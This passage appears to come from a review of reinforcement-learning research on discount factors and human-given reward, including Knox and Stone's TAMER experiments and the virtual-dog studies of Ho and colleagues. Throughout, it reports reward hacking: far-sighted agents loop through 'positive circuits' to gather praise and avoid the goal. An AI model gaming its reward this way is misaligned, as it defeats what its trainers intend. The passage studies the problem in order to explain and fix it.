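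The way the program compared turns may have contributed. It measured each turn's reward against the average over all turns of all attempts at a task. In a four-turn run with equal scores throughout, a sum with γ = 0.8 gives the first turn almost three times the reward of the last, because more scores follow it. At γ = 0.4, the first turn gets only 1.6 times as much. A lower γ makes the rewards depend more on the kernels and less on the position of the turn.

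On 100 new tasks, with 16 runs of eight turns each, the finished model's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed. A model trained on single attempts averaged 0.85 times, although both solved 82 per cent of the tasks. The single-attempt model was slightly better when it had only one turn. Learning from later turns helped, but a test of two discount factors on one kind of problem doesn't show that 0.4 is a good value for other agents.

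### Telling a learning aid from a change of goal

If an agent does better with a low γ, the designer needs to know why, because the two possible reasons call for different remedies. The low γ may have made the intended objective easier to learn, or it may have replaced that objective with another. (Proposals to use short-sighted training as a safety measure rely on the second effect.)

More data can help to distinguish a low γ that only prevents overfitting from one that changes what the agent pursues. In the first case, the advantage of the low γ should shrink as the agent gets more experience or a better model, as it did for Jiang and colleagues. Another form of regularisation at the full γ should also bring a similar gain in some tasks. But an agent with γ = 0.89 that must choose between a reward of 1 now and 3 after ten steps will take the 1 however much data it has, and so lose 2 each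 time if its trainer doesn't discount.

The designer can also score both agents on the far-sighted agent's objective. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO at γ = 1, it usually collected less undiscounted reward than when they trained it at a lower γ. The γ = 1 agent was trained to maximise undiscounted reward, so its lower score was due to poor learning.

The corridor where every move right earns 1 gives the opposite result. At γ = 0.9, the robot that shuttles between C and D maximises its objective, but the trainer prefers the one that walks straight to her. Better learning wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the combination of her rewards and that γ.

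## Rewards given by people, and why far-sighted agents may avoid the goal

In the corridor, a trainer who rewards every move towards her can end up with a far-sighted robot that never arrives. A programmer could avoid this by rewarding only the arrival. Whether the problem matters in practice depends on how people choose to give rewards. Several research groups have studied those choices by asking volunteers to train simulated robots, cars and dogs.

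### How an agent learns from a person's rewards

Teaching by reward appeals to researchers because the teacher doesn't need to know how to program, and the same simple controls work for any task. By 2011, people had trained agents this way to play Tetris, bake a simulated cake, operate a prosthesis and take part in an online text-based community. Knox and Stone suspect that giving rewards also takes less skill than demonstrating a task, since people can often judge a move they couldn't make themselves.

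In 2009 they introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which works in three steps.

1. The program decides which actions each reward was for. To allow for people's reaction time, the program in Knox and Stone's grid world assumes a delay of between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the robot began its current move 0.25 seconds before the key press, that move gets 40 per cent of the credit and the previous move gets 60 per cent.
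2. The program fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any state, including states she has never judged. It gives more weight to recent rewards, because trainers seem to change their standards as training goes on.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The third step ignores everything that happens after the next action, so TAMER is reinforcement learning with γ = 0. To study higher discount factors, Knox and Stone kept the first two steps and let the agent plan ahead using the predicted rewards.

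Other researchers had also used low discount factors with human trainers, although γ is rarely below 0.9 when programmers write the rewards. Of six other systems that Knox and Stone reviewed, one used 0.7, two used 0.75 and two used 0.9, which give effective horizons of about 3 to 10 steps. The sixth was the system with 5-millisecond steps, where a γ of 0.99 gave a horizon of half a second. Nobody had remarked on this pattern, and Knox and Stone had to write to the researchers for three of the values. They then investigated why low values had worked.

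### People give more reward than punishment

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found that trainers rewarded a beginner more often than they punished it, even though a beginner makes mostly mistakes. The trainers were 18 players of Sophie's Kitchen, a video game built for the study, who taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Players sent rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and the robot learned from them with γ = 0.75.

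On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion, that the robot had earned more praise as it improved.

Knox and Stone then checked records from two of their earlier experiments with TAMER, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill. They added up each trainer's positive and negative rewards. The positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the two totals were equal for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment. Many of those agents averaged less than one line.

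Knox and Stone call this tendency reward positivity. Thomaz and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Players may have treated the robot as a social being that needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have stopped punishing the robot because it seemed to ignore them, since a single punishment often has no visible effect on a learning agent. If the second explanation is right, a designer could reduce the bias by making the agent visibly respond to punishment. Thomaz and colleagues planned to try a robot that undid its last action when punished.

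All of these agents were short-sighted, with γ at 0 or 0.75. The figures therefore don't show how people would reward a far-sighted agent, which behaves differently and may receive different feedback.

### How positive rewards keep an agent from its goal

Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step towards her, including the step onto E, and −0.5 for every step away from her. The episode ends when the robot reaches E. This seems sensible, since she rewards every correct move and punishes every mistake.

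A robot on D can enter E and collect 1. It can also step back to C, return to D, and repeat this forever. Its return is then

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.5 this is worth nothing, so the robot enters E. At γ = 0.9 it is worth about 2.11, so the robot stays outside. The two choices have equal value when γ² + γ = 1.5, which gives γ ≈ 0.823. Above that value, the robot walks from A to D and then shuttles between C and D without reaching the trainer.

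Each trip from D to C and back earns 0.5 in total. This makes the trip a positive circuit, Knox and Stone's term for a loop of behaviour whose rewards add up to more than zero. If the trainer gives a reward of −p for a step back, the robot avoids the goal when γ² + γ is greater than 1 + p.

| Reward for a step back | The robot never enters E if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 |
| −0.5 | 0.823 |
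| −0.9 | 0.966 |
| −1 | no such value |

If the trainer gives −1 for each step back, the rewards around any loop in the corridor add up to zero or less, and the robot enters E at any γ. But this works only if she punishes each step back at least as strongly as she rewards each step forward. If she punishes even slightly less, the robot can still earn a positive total by going around a loop, and it will avoid E if γ is high enough.

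She could also try to make the goal more attractive. At γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth about 24.6, so she would have to give the robot a reward of about 25 for entering E. If each key press sends a reward of 1, she would have to press the key 25 times for that one move. At γ = 1, the return from shuttling is infinite, so no finite reward for entering E is enough.

Other tasks have similar loops, such as a robot walking in a circle or staying in place by pushing against a wall. Knox and Stone point out that any task with predictable moves contains such a loop if the agent can return to a state it has left. To gain reward by avoiding the goal, the agent needs only one loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, even if the trainer punishes it everywhere else. Because people tend to give mostly positive rewards, Knox and Stone expected such loops to be common, and predicted that agents with low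 discount factors would do better in tasks that end at a goal.

Programmers had already found positive circuits in reward rules they wrote themselves, and they can rewrite a rule when they notice one. A trainer who reacts to one move at a time has no rule to inspect. Knox and Stone suspect that giving rewards without any positive circuit may be "severely unnatural" for people.

### The same rewards at different discount factors

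Knox and Stone first tested their prediction on rewards that people had already given. They reported the experiment in a conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and again in their 2014 article. The task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car between two hills is too weak to drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to build speed.

Knox and Stone took the records of the 19 people who had trained mountain-car agents with TAMER and built a model to predict each person's rewards. They then held these models fixed and trained new agents on them at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. They measured performance over the last 500 episodes.

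Performance fell as the discount factor γ rose. At γ = 0.99, the agents trained on 18 of the 19 models used all 400 steps without reaching the top, the worst possible result. At γ = 1, this happened with all 19 models.

These agents failed at the task even though they succeeded at their learning objective. For all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of them, it collected more reward at every discount factor that led to complete failure than at any that didn't. The other three broke this pattern by 15 per cent or less. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each drove round roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds until time ran out.

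The course of learning also suggests that the objective caused the failure. At γ = 1, the agents performed well at first, then quickly got worse until they never reached the top. With practice, they learned to find the circuits. If poor learning were the cause, more practice should have improved their performance.

Knox and Stone mention two weaknesses of the experiment. Their learning algorithm may not have found the best policy at discount factors between 0 and 1, so another algorithm might give different results there. (This doesn't apply at γ = 1, where any endless loop with a positive total reward is optimal.) More importantly, the people had trained agents with γ = 0. Such agents respond to immediate reward, which may have encouraged their trainers to reward each good move. People might have given different rewards if they had watched a far-sighted agent drive in circles.

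### Training a far-sighted agent directly

In the next experiment, Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each one to an agent with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent was a green robot in the 30-square grid, and the shortest route from its start to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone told trainers to use "reward and punishment" to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible, but let them decide what to reward.

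Trainers watched a video, steered the robot themselves and had a practice session. The real session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps (about four minutes). Five direct trips take 95 steps, so the robot had time for some mistakes. Knox and Stone excluded people who gave almost no feedback, along with a few records that contained errors. This left 42 trainers, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

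Success fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. They counted a trainer as fully successful if her robot reached the water all five times. Given the sizes of the groups, only one set of counts matches the probabilities they report:

| γ | Trainers | Fully successful | Probability of the difference from γ = 0 arising by chance |
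|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.0325 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.0006 |

The seven trainers at γ = 0.99 did worse than those at 0.9 and better than those at 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. The experiment doesn't establish whether 0 is better than 0.7, since those groups differ by a single failure.

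Trainers of far-sighted robots also gave more punishment. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more reward than punishment. At γ = 0.7, five of the eight did, two gave more punishment than reward, and one gave equal amounts. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most gave more punishment than reward. Across all 42 trainers, two thirds gave mostly positive reward. Trainers therefore commonly give more reward than punishment, but the balance depends partly on the agent.

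Knox and Stone found that, in each group, the robots whose trainers gave a ratio of reward to punishment above a certain threshold never reached the water, while all the others did. This threshold fell as γ rose. The pattern would be puzzling without positive circuits, because a robot that gets more praise usually performs better. In the corridor, however, the higher γ is, the more heavily a trainer has to punish backward steps to get the robot to the goal.

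Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why successful trainers gave more punishment at high γ. The first is that trainers who gave too much reward failed, so those who succeeded were the harsher ones. The second is that some trainers adapted to the robot. One trainer, whose robot had γ = 0.9, wrote afterwards that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. In Sophie's Kitchen, with its lower γ, some players may have had the opposite impression and given up on punishment.

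After training, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's reward model for loops that started and ended on the same square and had a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3 per cent, though the article's preview of results gives 86.6 per cent). About half of the trainers who mostly punished their robots still created such a loop. The other seven trainers all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment, and all taught robots with γ at 0.7 or above.

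A robot with γ = 1 that maximised its return under any of those 35 models would never go to the water. Many of the same models still worked well for short-sighted robots. All ten robots with γ = 0 reached the water five times, although each trainer had created a positive circuit.

A designer could prevent positive circuits by turning every human reward into a negative number, so that the agent always wants to finish. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every end state is a goal. If a robot could end its episode by falling down the stairs, this scheme would make the fall attractive. They wanted trainers to be able to teach an agent which end states to seek and which to avoid.

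Each experiment lacks the other's main weakness. The mountain-car agents all learned from the same 19 sets of rewards, so the differences between them came from γ, but their trainers never saw them. The grid-world trainers saw the robot they were training and could adapt to it, but each discount factor had its own small group of trainers.

Both tasks were small and ended only at a goal, and the trainers had the same two keys in both. In the conference paper, Knox and Stone warn that other values for the keys, other instructions or other algorithms might give qualitatively different results, and that researchers need more evidence before concluding that γ = 0 is ideal for human reward. The argument about positive circuits also depends on the episode ending at the goal, and Knox and Stone went on to test what happens when it doesn't.

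### Whether people mean reward as an incentive

The trainers in these experiments kept rewarding good moves even when the robot had stopped making progress. They may have meant each reward to tell the robot that the move was right, without expecting it to go back and earn the reward again. Knox and Stone allow for this in a note to their conference paper and say that researchers may eventually need a different word from "reward" for this kind of feedback.

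Players in Sophie's Kitchen used rewards as messages that the robot could not interpret. They could reward a particular object by clicking on it, and the instructions described rewards as feedback on what the robot had done. Yet 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of the robot. Thomaz and colleagues could see nothing the robot had done that these rewards might refer to, and concluded that the players were pointing out what it should use next.

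Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed an experiment to separate incentives from messages. People trained a virtual dog in a three-by-three yard of tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right corner by going up twice and then right twice. It had to stay out of the other four tiles, which were a garden.

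They compared two kinds of learner. One treats feedback as reward and maximises the discounted total. The other treats each response as a signal that the move was right or wrong, and prefers the moves marked as right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) later gave this second learner a more precise form. This version starts with a set of possible target policies and assumes that a trainer usually rewards moves that match her target and punishes moves that don't. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which targets best fit the feedback so far, then makes the move most likely to be right.

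In the corridor, suppose a robot on C initially thinks that left and right are equally likely to be correct. It assumes that the trainer praises a correct move 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If it moves right and she praises it, the probability that right is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The same praise on a later visit raises it to about 0.99. More praise makes the robot more confident but gives it no reason to return to C for more, so positive circuits don't keep this learner from the goal.

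A reward-maximising learner with γ = 0 would also behave well, because it just repeats whatever earned praise. The two kinds of learner differ only if the reward-maximiser cares about later rewards.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move in the yard. After each move, participants set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Ho, Littman and colleagues added up each person's feedback for a six-step loop in which the dog walks up the path, turns towards the house, and cuts down through the garden to its starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. Only one person's pattern of feedback suited a reward-maximising dog.

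These people might have assumed that dogs don't think ahead, in which case their feedback would also have made sense as an incentive. To check, the researchers asked them about the dogs' preferences. About nine in ten said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. They evidently thought later praise could make up for earlier scolding. They may still have doubted that a dog would plan a detour to get the praise, which these questions didn't test.

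In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues analysed the same data further and added new experiments. They calculated how a dog with γ = 0.99 would behave if it maximised each person's rewards, and found that it would end up in a loop for 38 of the 39 people.

They also found two common styles of training. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 16 rewarded the dog for any move along the path, even one away from the house. If a trainer in the corridor gave a reward of 1 for every move in either direction, the robot would avoid the goal at any γ above 0. At γ = 0 it would have no preference between entering E and turning back, so short-sighted learning alone would not be enough. The trainer would have to give larger rewards for moves in the right direction.

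The labels on the slider could have influenced the results, since praise sounds like a message and a biscuit sounds like an incentive. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could give only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half could give only words. Of the 40 people who gave physical feedback, 36 created a positive circuit that, by their own account, the dog would enjoy, as did 35 of the 40 who used words.

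### Whether trainers change their rewards

A good trainer might give treats generously at first and withdraw them once the dog knows what to do. In another of the 2015 experiments, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "game days" without being told that it followed a script. The dog improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the six-step loop on the eighth. By then people had reduced their rewards for correct steps, but they still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

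A longer version in the 2019 paper had 41 people, and the dog behaved perfectly for seven days in a row before walking the loop. The loop's average total was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So people do withdraw rewards over time, but correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43 each on the day of the loop. Ho and colleagues note that the dog could still have had other positive circuits, and that trainers who wanted to remove this one could easily have made its total negative.

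Because scripted dogs can't exploit their trainers, Ho and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with 180 people, in which the dog learned from the feedback. Each person trained one of six learning programs for ten game days of up to ten steps each. Four programs maximised reward and two inferred what the trainer wanted. The instructions promised a bonus that depended on how well the dog later did alone, so trainers had a reason to change a method that wasn't working.

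In all three experiments, people were much more successful at teaching the programs that inferred their wishes than the ones that maximised reward. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path about as well in most comparisons, but instead of going into the house, they often walked back and forth outside it to collect rewards for steps along the path, much as the robot in the corridor shuttles between C and D.

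All six programs could learn the task in this yard within the time limit. In simulations, an artificial trainer taught them by rewarding the dog only for entering the house and punishing it for walking backwards or entering the garden. When it instead rewarded each correct step, as most people do, it was effective mainly with the programs that inferred the intended behavior.

Among the reward-maximising dogs, those that planned with a model of the yard did worse than those that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues explain that these weaker learners sometimes reached the house because they had failed to find the more rewarding loop. A better learning algorithm would therefore have made the dog less useful to its trainer.

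People did not cut the rewards that the dogs were exploiting. In the first of the three experiments, the dogs that planned with a model even received slightly more reward for steps along the path than those that learned by trial and error. Random moves made it hard to see what these dogs had learned, but trainers did not cut their rewards in the second experiment either, where the dogs made no random moves. In the third, people taught a four-year-old boy called Alex to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor and keep off a white carpet. Again, the rewards for intermediate steps did not detectably depend on how the learner used them.

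This is compatible with Knox and Stone's grid world, where trainers gave more punishment when γ was high. Knox and Stone compared total reward with total punishment, while Ho and colleagues looked at the reward for particular correct moves. A robot that keeps turning back gives its trainer more mistakes to punish, so the balance can shift towards punishment even if she rewards each correct move as before. Some trainers in the grid world did change their methods, such as the one who gave up on the reward key, but neither study suggests that designers can rely on trainers doing so.

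The experiments with dogs used a very small yard, and the trainers were online workers who knew that the dogs weren't real. The virtual biscuits cost them nothing. Someone who had to buy the biscuits, or who lived with the dog for months, might withdraw rewards sooner. But designers who want agents to learn from ordinary users will often get brief feedback that costs the users nothing, and the results suggest that most of it will contain positive circuits.

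In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners also generally do better when they treat such feedback as information about how valuable an action is. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences but stops reading his work after he graduates. If the student wrote clearly only to earn praise, he should now stop, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food, but if he took the praise as information about good writing, he has reason to continue. Similarly, a trainer who wants her robot to keep working after she stops giving feedback needs it to treat that feedback as information.

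## Removing the end of the episode

A far-sighted robot avoids its trainer because reaching her ends the episode and all further praise. The designer can solve this by making the robot short-sighted or by letting the episode continue after the robot reaches the goal. Knox and Stone next tested the continuing version of their task, in which a robot that enters the goal goes back to the start and keeps collecting reward.

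Only the agent's calculation has to change. When the agent works out the value of a move into the goal, it adds γ times the value of the start square instead of zero. Knox and Stone point out that the designer could get the same effect by keeping the end state and giving the agent a fixed reward there at every step forever, provided that those rewards are worth as much as starting again. In the corridor with a reward of 1 for every move right, the reward in the end state would have to be 1 per step.

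### Why praise stops paying for delay

Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives 0 for every move right and −1 for every move left. Walking straight from A to E has a return of 0 and any other behaviour has a negative return, so the robot comes to her at every γ, even if the episode ends at E. Now suppose she adds 1 to every reward, so that a move right earns 1 and a move left earns 0. The difference between the two rewards is unchanged, but the robot now stays away from her if γ is above 0.618.

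Adding a constant c to every reward has different effects in the two kinds of task. If the task never ends, every policy's return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ).

This is the same for all policies, so their ranking doesn't change. If the episode ends after T steps, the return rises by only

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ),

which is larger the longer the episode lasts. Each further step of delay adds cγ^T. A positive c therefore pays the robot for taking its time, and a negative c charges it for doing so. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the corridor works out as follows for a robot that starts on A:

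| Behaviour | Return with 0 and −1 | Return with 1 and 0, episode ends at E | Return with 1 and 0, task continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to E | 0 | 3.44 | 10 |
| Walk to D, then shuttle between C and D | −3.84 | 6.16 | 6.16 |

The shuttling robot collects the full bonus of 10 in both versions because its episode never ends. The robot that walks to the trainer gets the full bonus only if the task continues. In that case, walking forward earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1−γ). No policy can do better at any γ below 1, since no reward is larger than 1.

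Shifting rewards in the other direction can also spoil an episodic task. *Reward Centering* gives the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward 0, so an agent that wanders forever does as well as one that takes the shortest route.

The argument shows that general generosity is harmless in a continuing task, but other ways of giving rewards may not be. A trip through the goal and back to the start is now one loop among several, and a robot with γ close to 1 chooses the loop with the most reward per step. If the trainer gives 5 for the move from C to D, 1 for every other move right and 0 for moves left, shuttling between C and D earns 2.5 per step and the full trip earns 2, so a far-sighted robot still doesn't come to her. If she also gives 5 for the step onto E, the full trip earns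 3 and the robot keeps coming. If a trainer rewards any move along the path, in either direction, as many did with the virtual dogs, the robot is indifferent between policies, because each is worth 1/(1−γ).

### How VI-TAMER works

Knox and Stone call their far-sighted learner VI-TAMER. VI stands for value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state again and again. The program credits key presses to recent moves and models the trainer's rewards as TAMER does. In the grid, the model has one bump-shaped function centred on each square, so a reward on one square slightly changes the predictions for its neighbours. Two other processes run at the same time:

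1. Every 20 milliseconds, value iteration goes through all 30 squares and replaces each value V(s) with the largest value of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′) over the four possible moves. R̂(s, a) is the reward the model predicts for move a, and s′ is the square where that move ends.
2. When the robot is due to move, it picks the action with the highest R̂(s, a) + γV(s′).

The values start at zero, and the program keeps them when the reward model changes, so value iteration only has to correct them. Value iteration also needs a model of where each move leads, which the designer supplies. In this model, the designer makes the task continuing by setting s′ to the start square for a move into the goal. With γ = 0, the term γV(s′) disappears and VI-TAMER is the same as TAMER.

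### The continuing experiment

Knox and Stone first reported this experiment in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, a 2013 conference paper. They repeated the study in which people taught a robot to find water in a grid. They kept the same five discount factors and changed only what happened at the goal. They recruited 25 trainers for each discount factor and had 107 in total after the same kinds of exclusions as before.

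Success no longer fell as γ rose towards 1. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got their robot to the water five times within 300 steps, the highest rate of any group. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did. Only γ = 1 looked worse, with 12 of 23. Its difference from γ = 0.99 was the closest to significant of any pair, but could still be due to chance (p = 0.0574). Knox and Stone had expected γ = 1 to do badly, because any loop with a positive total reward has an infinite return here without discounting.

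Removing the end of the episode also reversed the relation between reward and success. When the episode ended at the goal, the robots with the highest ratio of reward to punishment never reached it. In the continuing task, at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, more successful robots received proportionally more reward, as one would expect if trainers reward good work.

The episodic and continuing experiments took place at different times, so their trainers may have differed. Comparing the groups at γ = 0 helps check for this, because a robot that ignores everything after its next move can't be affected by whether the task ends. All ten trainers fully succeeded at γ = 0 in the episodic experiment. The rate was somewhat lower in the continuing one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.289). If the trainers in the later, continuing experiment were less skilled, the improvement at γ =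 0.99 is more impressive.

Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. (They don't count the earlier system with 5-millisecond steps, because its horizon was so short.)

### Teaching a goal or teaching a route

Short-sighted robots did about as well, so designers had no reason to choose a high γ based on success rates alone. Knox and Stone looked for a reason by examining what the robots had learned besides the route.

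With γ near 1, a reward for arriving is enough to teach the goal. But a trainer can also give +1 for every move along her preferred route and −1 for every other move, which doesn't teach the robot what the route is for. Participants' accounts of how they had trained their robots supported the idea that people use rules like this, so the robots may well have learned only a route.

Knox and Stone tested the robots that had reached the water five times within 300 steps. They first placed each robot on ten squares away from the best route and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. Robots with higher discount factors reached it more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 succeeded from all ten squares. Knox and Stone warn that the groups with different discount factors may also have differed in how often they had visited these squares during training. A robot could also pass this test by returning to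 the route and following it as before.

Their other test ruled that out. They blocked the best route with an obstacle two squares below the goal and set the predicted reward for moving into the obstacle to zero. The robots again had 100 steps.

| γ | Successfully trained robots | Reached the goal around the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.9 | – | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

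Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so the difference is probably real. But more than half of the robots at γ = 0.99 still failed.

A simple calculation shows why γ matters so much here. Suppose a trainer has given a reward of 1 for each of the 16 moves from the start to the obstacle and nothing for any other move, and the way around takes 10 moves. A robot at the obstacle can step back and forth on the old route, earning 1 on every second move. Alternatively, it can go around to the goal, return to the start and earn 16 rewards in a row on each trip.

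| γ | Stepping back and forth | Going around |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 3.04 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 58.4 |

A robot gains from the detour only if it gives enough weight to future reward. If the trainer praised some part of the route more than the rest, looping there could earn the robot more reward than the detour even at γ = 0.99. This may have happened to some of the ten robots that failed.

Knox and Stone conclude that robots with higher discount factors learn about the goal itself. The calculation suggests a weaker conclusion. The robot in the calculation takes the detour to the goal, although nobody rewarded it for arriving, because arriving returns it to the start of a well-praised route. It would lose that reason if it learned that arriving no longer took it back there. A trainer who wants the robot to seek the goal for its own sake should reward it for arriving.

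### When the robot updates only nearby values

Value iteration can update all 30 squares 40 times per move, but most interesting tasks have far too many states for that. Many common algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update the values of states near the agent. To test the effect of this, Knox and Stone used a variant called aVI-TAMER. It simulates sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current square and updates only the values along them. It chooses the sequences with a tree-search method that had worked well in the game of Go.

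Knox and Stone kept γ at 0.99 and the task continuing, and compared 22 trainers with VI-TAMER and 19 with aVI-TAMER. Robots with VI-TAMER first reached the goal after 93 steps on average, and robots with aVI-TAMER after 272. Significantly more robots with VI-TAMER reached the goal ten times within 450 steps. VI-TAMER made more updates per move (4,800, against a median of 589), but Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much. With four possible moves on each square, even four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of the search by less than one move.

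They suspect the cause is praise combined with starting values of zero. If a robot has collected an average of 0.5 per step around its start, the values there climb towards 0.5/(1−0.99), or 50. Squares it has never updated still have a value of zero, even if they lie on the way to the goal. The robot therefore turns back to where it has been, which raises the values there further. The trainer can't correct this, because she can only judge moves that the robot makes. Knox and Stone observe that the robot has to reach the goal to learn the rewards that would have led it there.

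So adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best policy of a continuing task unchanged, but it can make that policy harder to find because it shifts the true values by c/(1−γ), away from the initial estimates. This also happens with rewards that programmers write. *Reward Centering* added constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards of a queueing task, and the speed at which ordinary Q-learning learned varied widely. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks, and almost every combination of task and algorithm did much worse. On a walking humanoid, three of the four algorithms ended up doing worse than random behaviour.

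One possible fix is to start with high values, so that squares the robot hasn't visited look attractive. Knox and Stone think this would fail with human trainers because the robot would explore everywhere, often against its trainer's feedback, and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also keeps changing. Resetting the values to a high level after each change would erase what the program had learned, and if it set them high only once, the effect would wear off before new rewards came in. In their later article, they consider the milder option of starting the reward model at an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting the average from every reward, as in *Reward Centering*, has a similar effect. In experiments without human trainers, it made Q-learning insensitive to constants added to the rewards.

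Another option is to show the agent the way once. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a 30-square grid with the same 19-move shortest route and an agent that also updated only nearby values. Before training, a person steered the agent to the goal, and the program used rewards inferred from that trip as the starting point for its reward model. The agent then needed fewer steps and less feedback to learn the best route at all four discount factors tested, from 0 to 0.99, with the largest gain at 0.99. With γ at 0.9 or 0.99, agents that had seen a demonstration needed three or four trips, while the others needed five to eight.

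This is limited evidence about ordinary users. One of the paper's authors did all the training, with ten runs per condition. Between 61 and 82 per cent of the feedback was negative, whereas the problem with nearby updates seems to come from trainers who mostly praise. Li and colleagues also didn't compare episodic with continuing tasks.

### Mountain car again

Knox and Stone again trained new agents on the 19 reward models from people who had trained the mountain-car agent, but this time they sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. At every discount factor from 0.3 up, the agents did significantly better than in the episodic version. The improvement was 4.7 steps per trip at γ = 0.3 and 153 steps at γ = 0.99.

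Even so, far-sighted agents did much worse than short-sighted ones. Performance was best at γ = 0.7, where trips were 8.4 steps shorter than at γ = 0, though chance could explain that difference. Performance fell steadily at higher values of γ and was especially poor above 0.9. This learning algorithm also updates mainly the states near the agent, which may be why it did not repeat VI-TAMER's success. The earlier caveat that people gave these rewards to agents with γ = 0 applies here too.

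### When the task can end in failure

All these tasks could end only in success, so in the episodic versions a trainer could succeed just by punishing every move. To prevent this, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the goal. If the pit were 3 moves away and the goal 19, a penalty of 1 per move at γ = 0.99 would make reaching the pit worth −2.97 and reaching the goal worth −17.4, so the robot would go to the pit. In the continuing version, both the pit and the goal lead back to the start, and the same penalties make every policy worth −100.

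Knox and Stone tested both algorithms on both versions of the task at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each group. VI-TAMER in the continuing task did better on all three measures than either VI-TAMER in the episodic task or aVI-TAMER in the continuing task. Four of these six differences were significant at the 0.05 level, and a fifth narrowly missed it. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to make the continuing version's advantage clearer for aVI-TAMER too, but they found no significant difference between the two versions for that algorithm.

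In the episodic task, aVI-TAMER unexpectedly beat VI-TAMER. Significantly more of its robots reached the goal ten times (p = 0.0365), though the difference in how quickly they first arrived was negligible. Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find loops of behaviour that earned praise and would have kept it from the goal. They write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". The virtual dogs showed the same pattern. A designer could mistake such a result for a sign that the objective is sound, and then see the behaviour get worse when she improves the algorithm.

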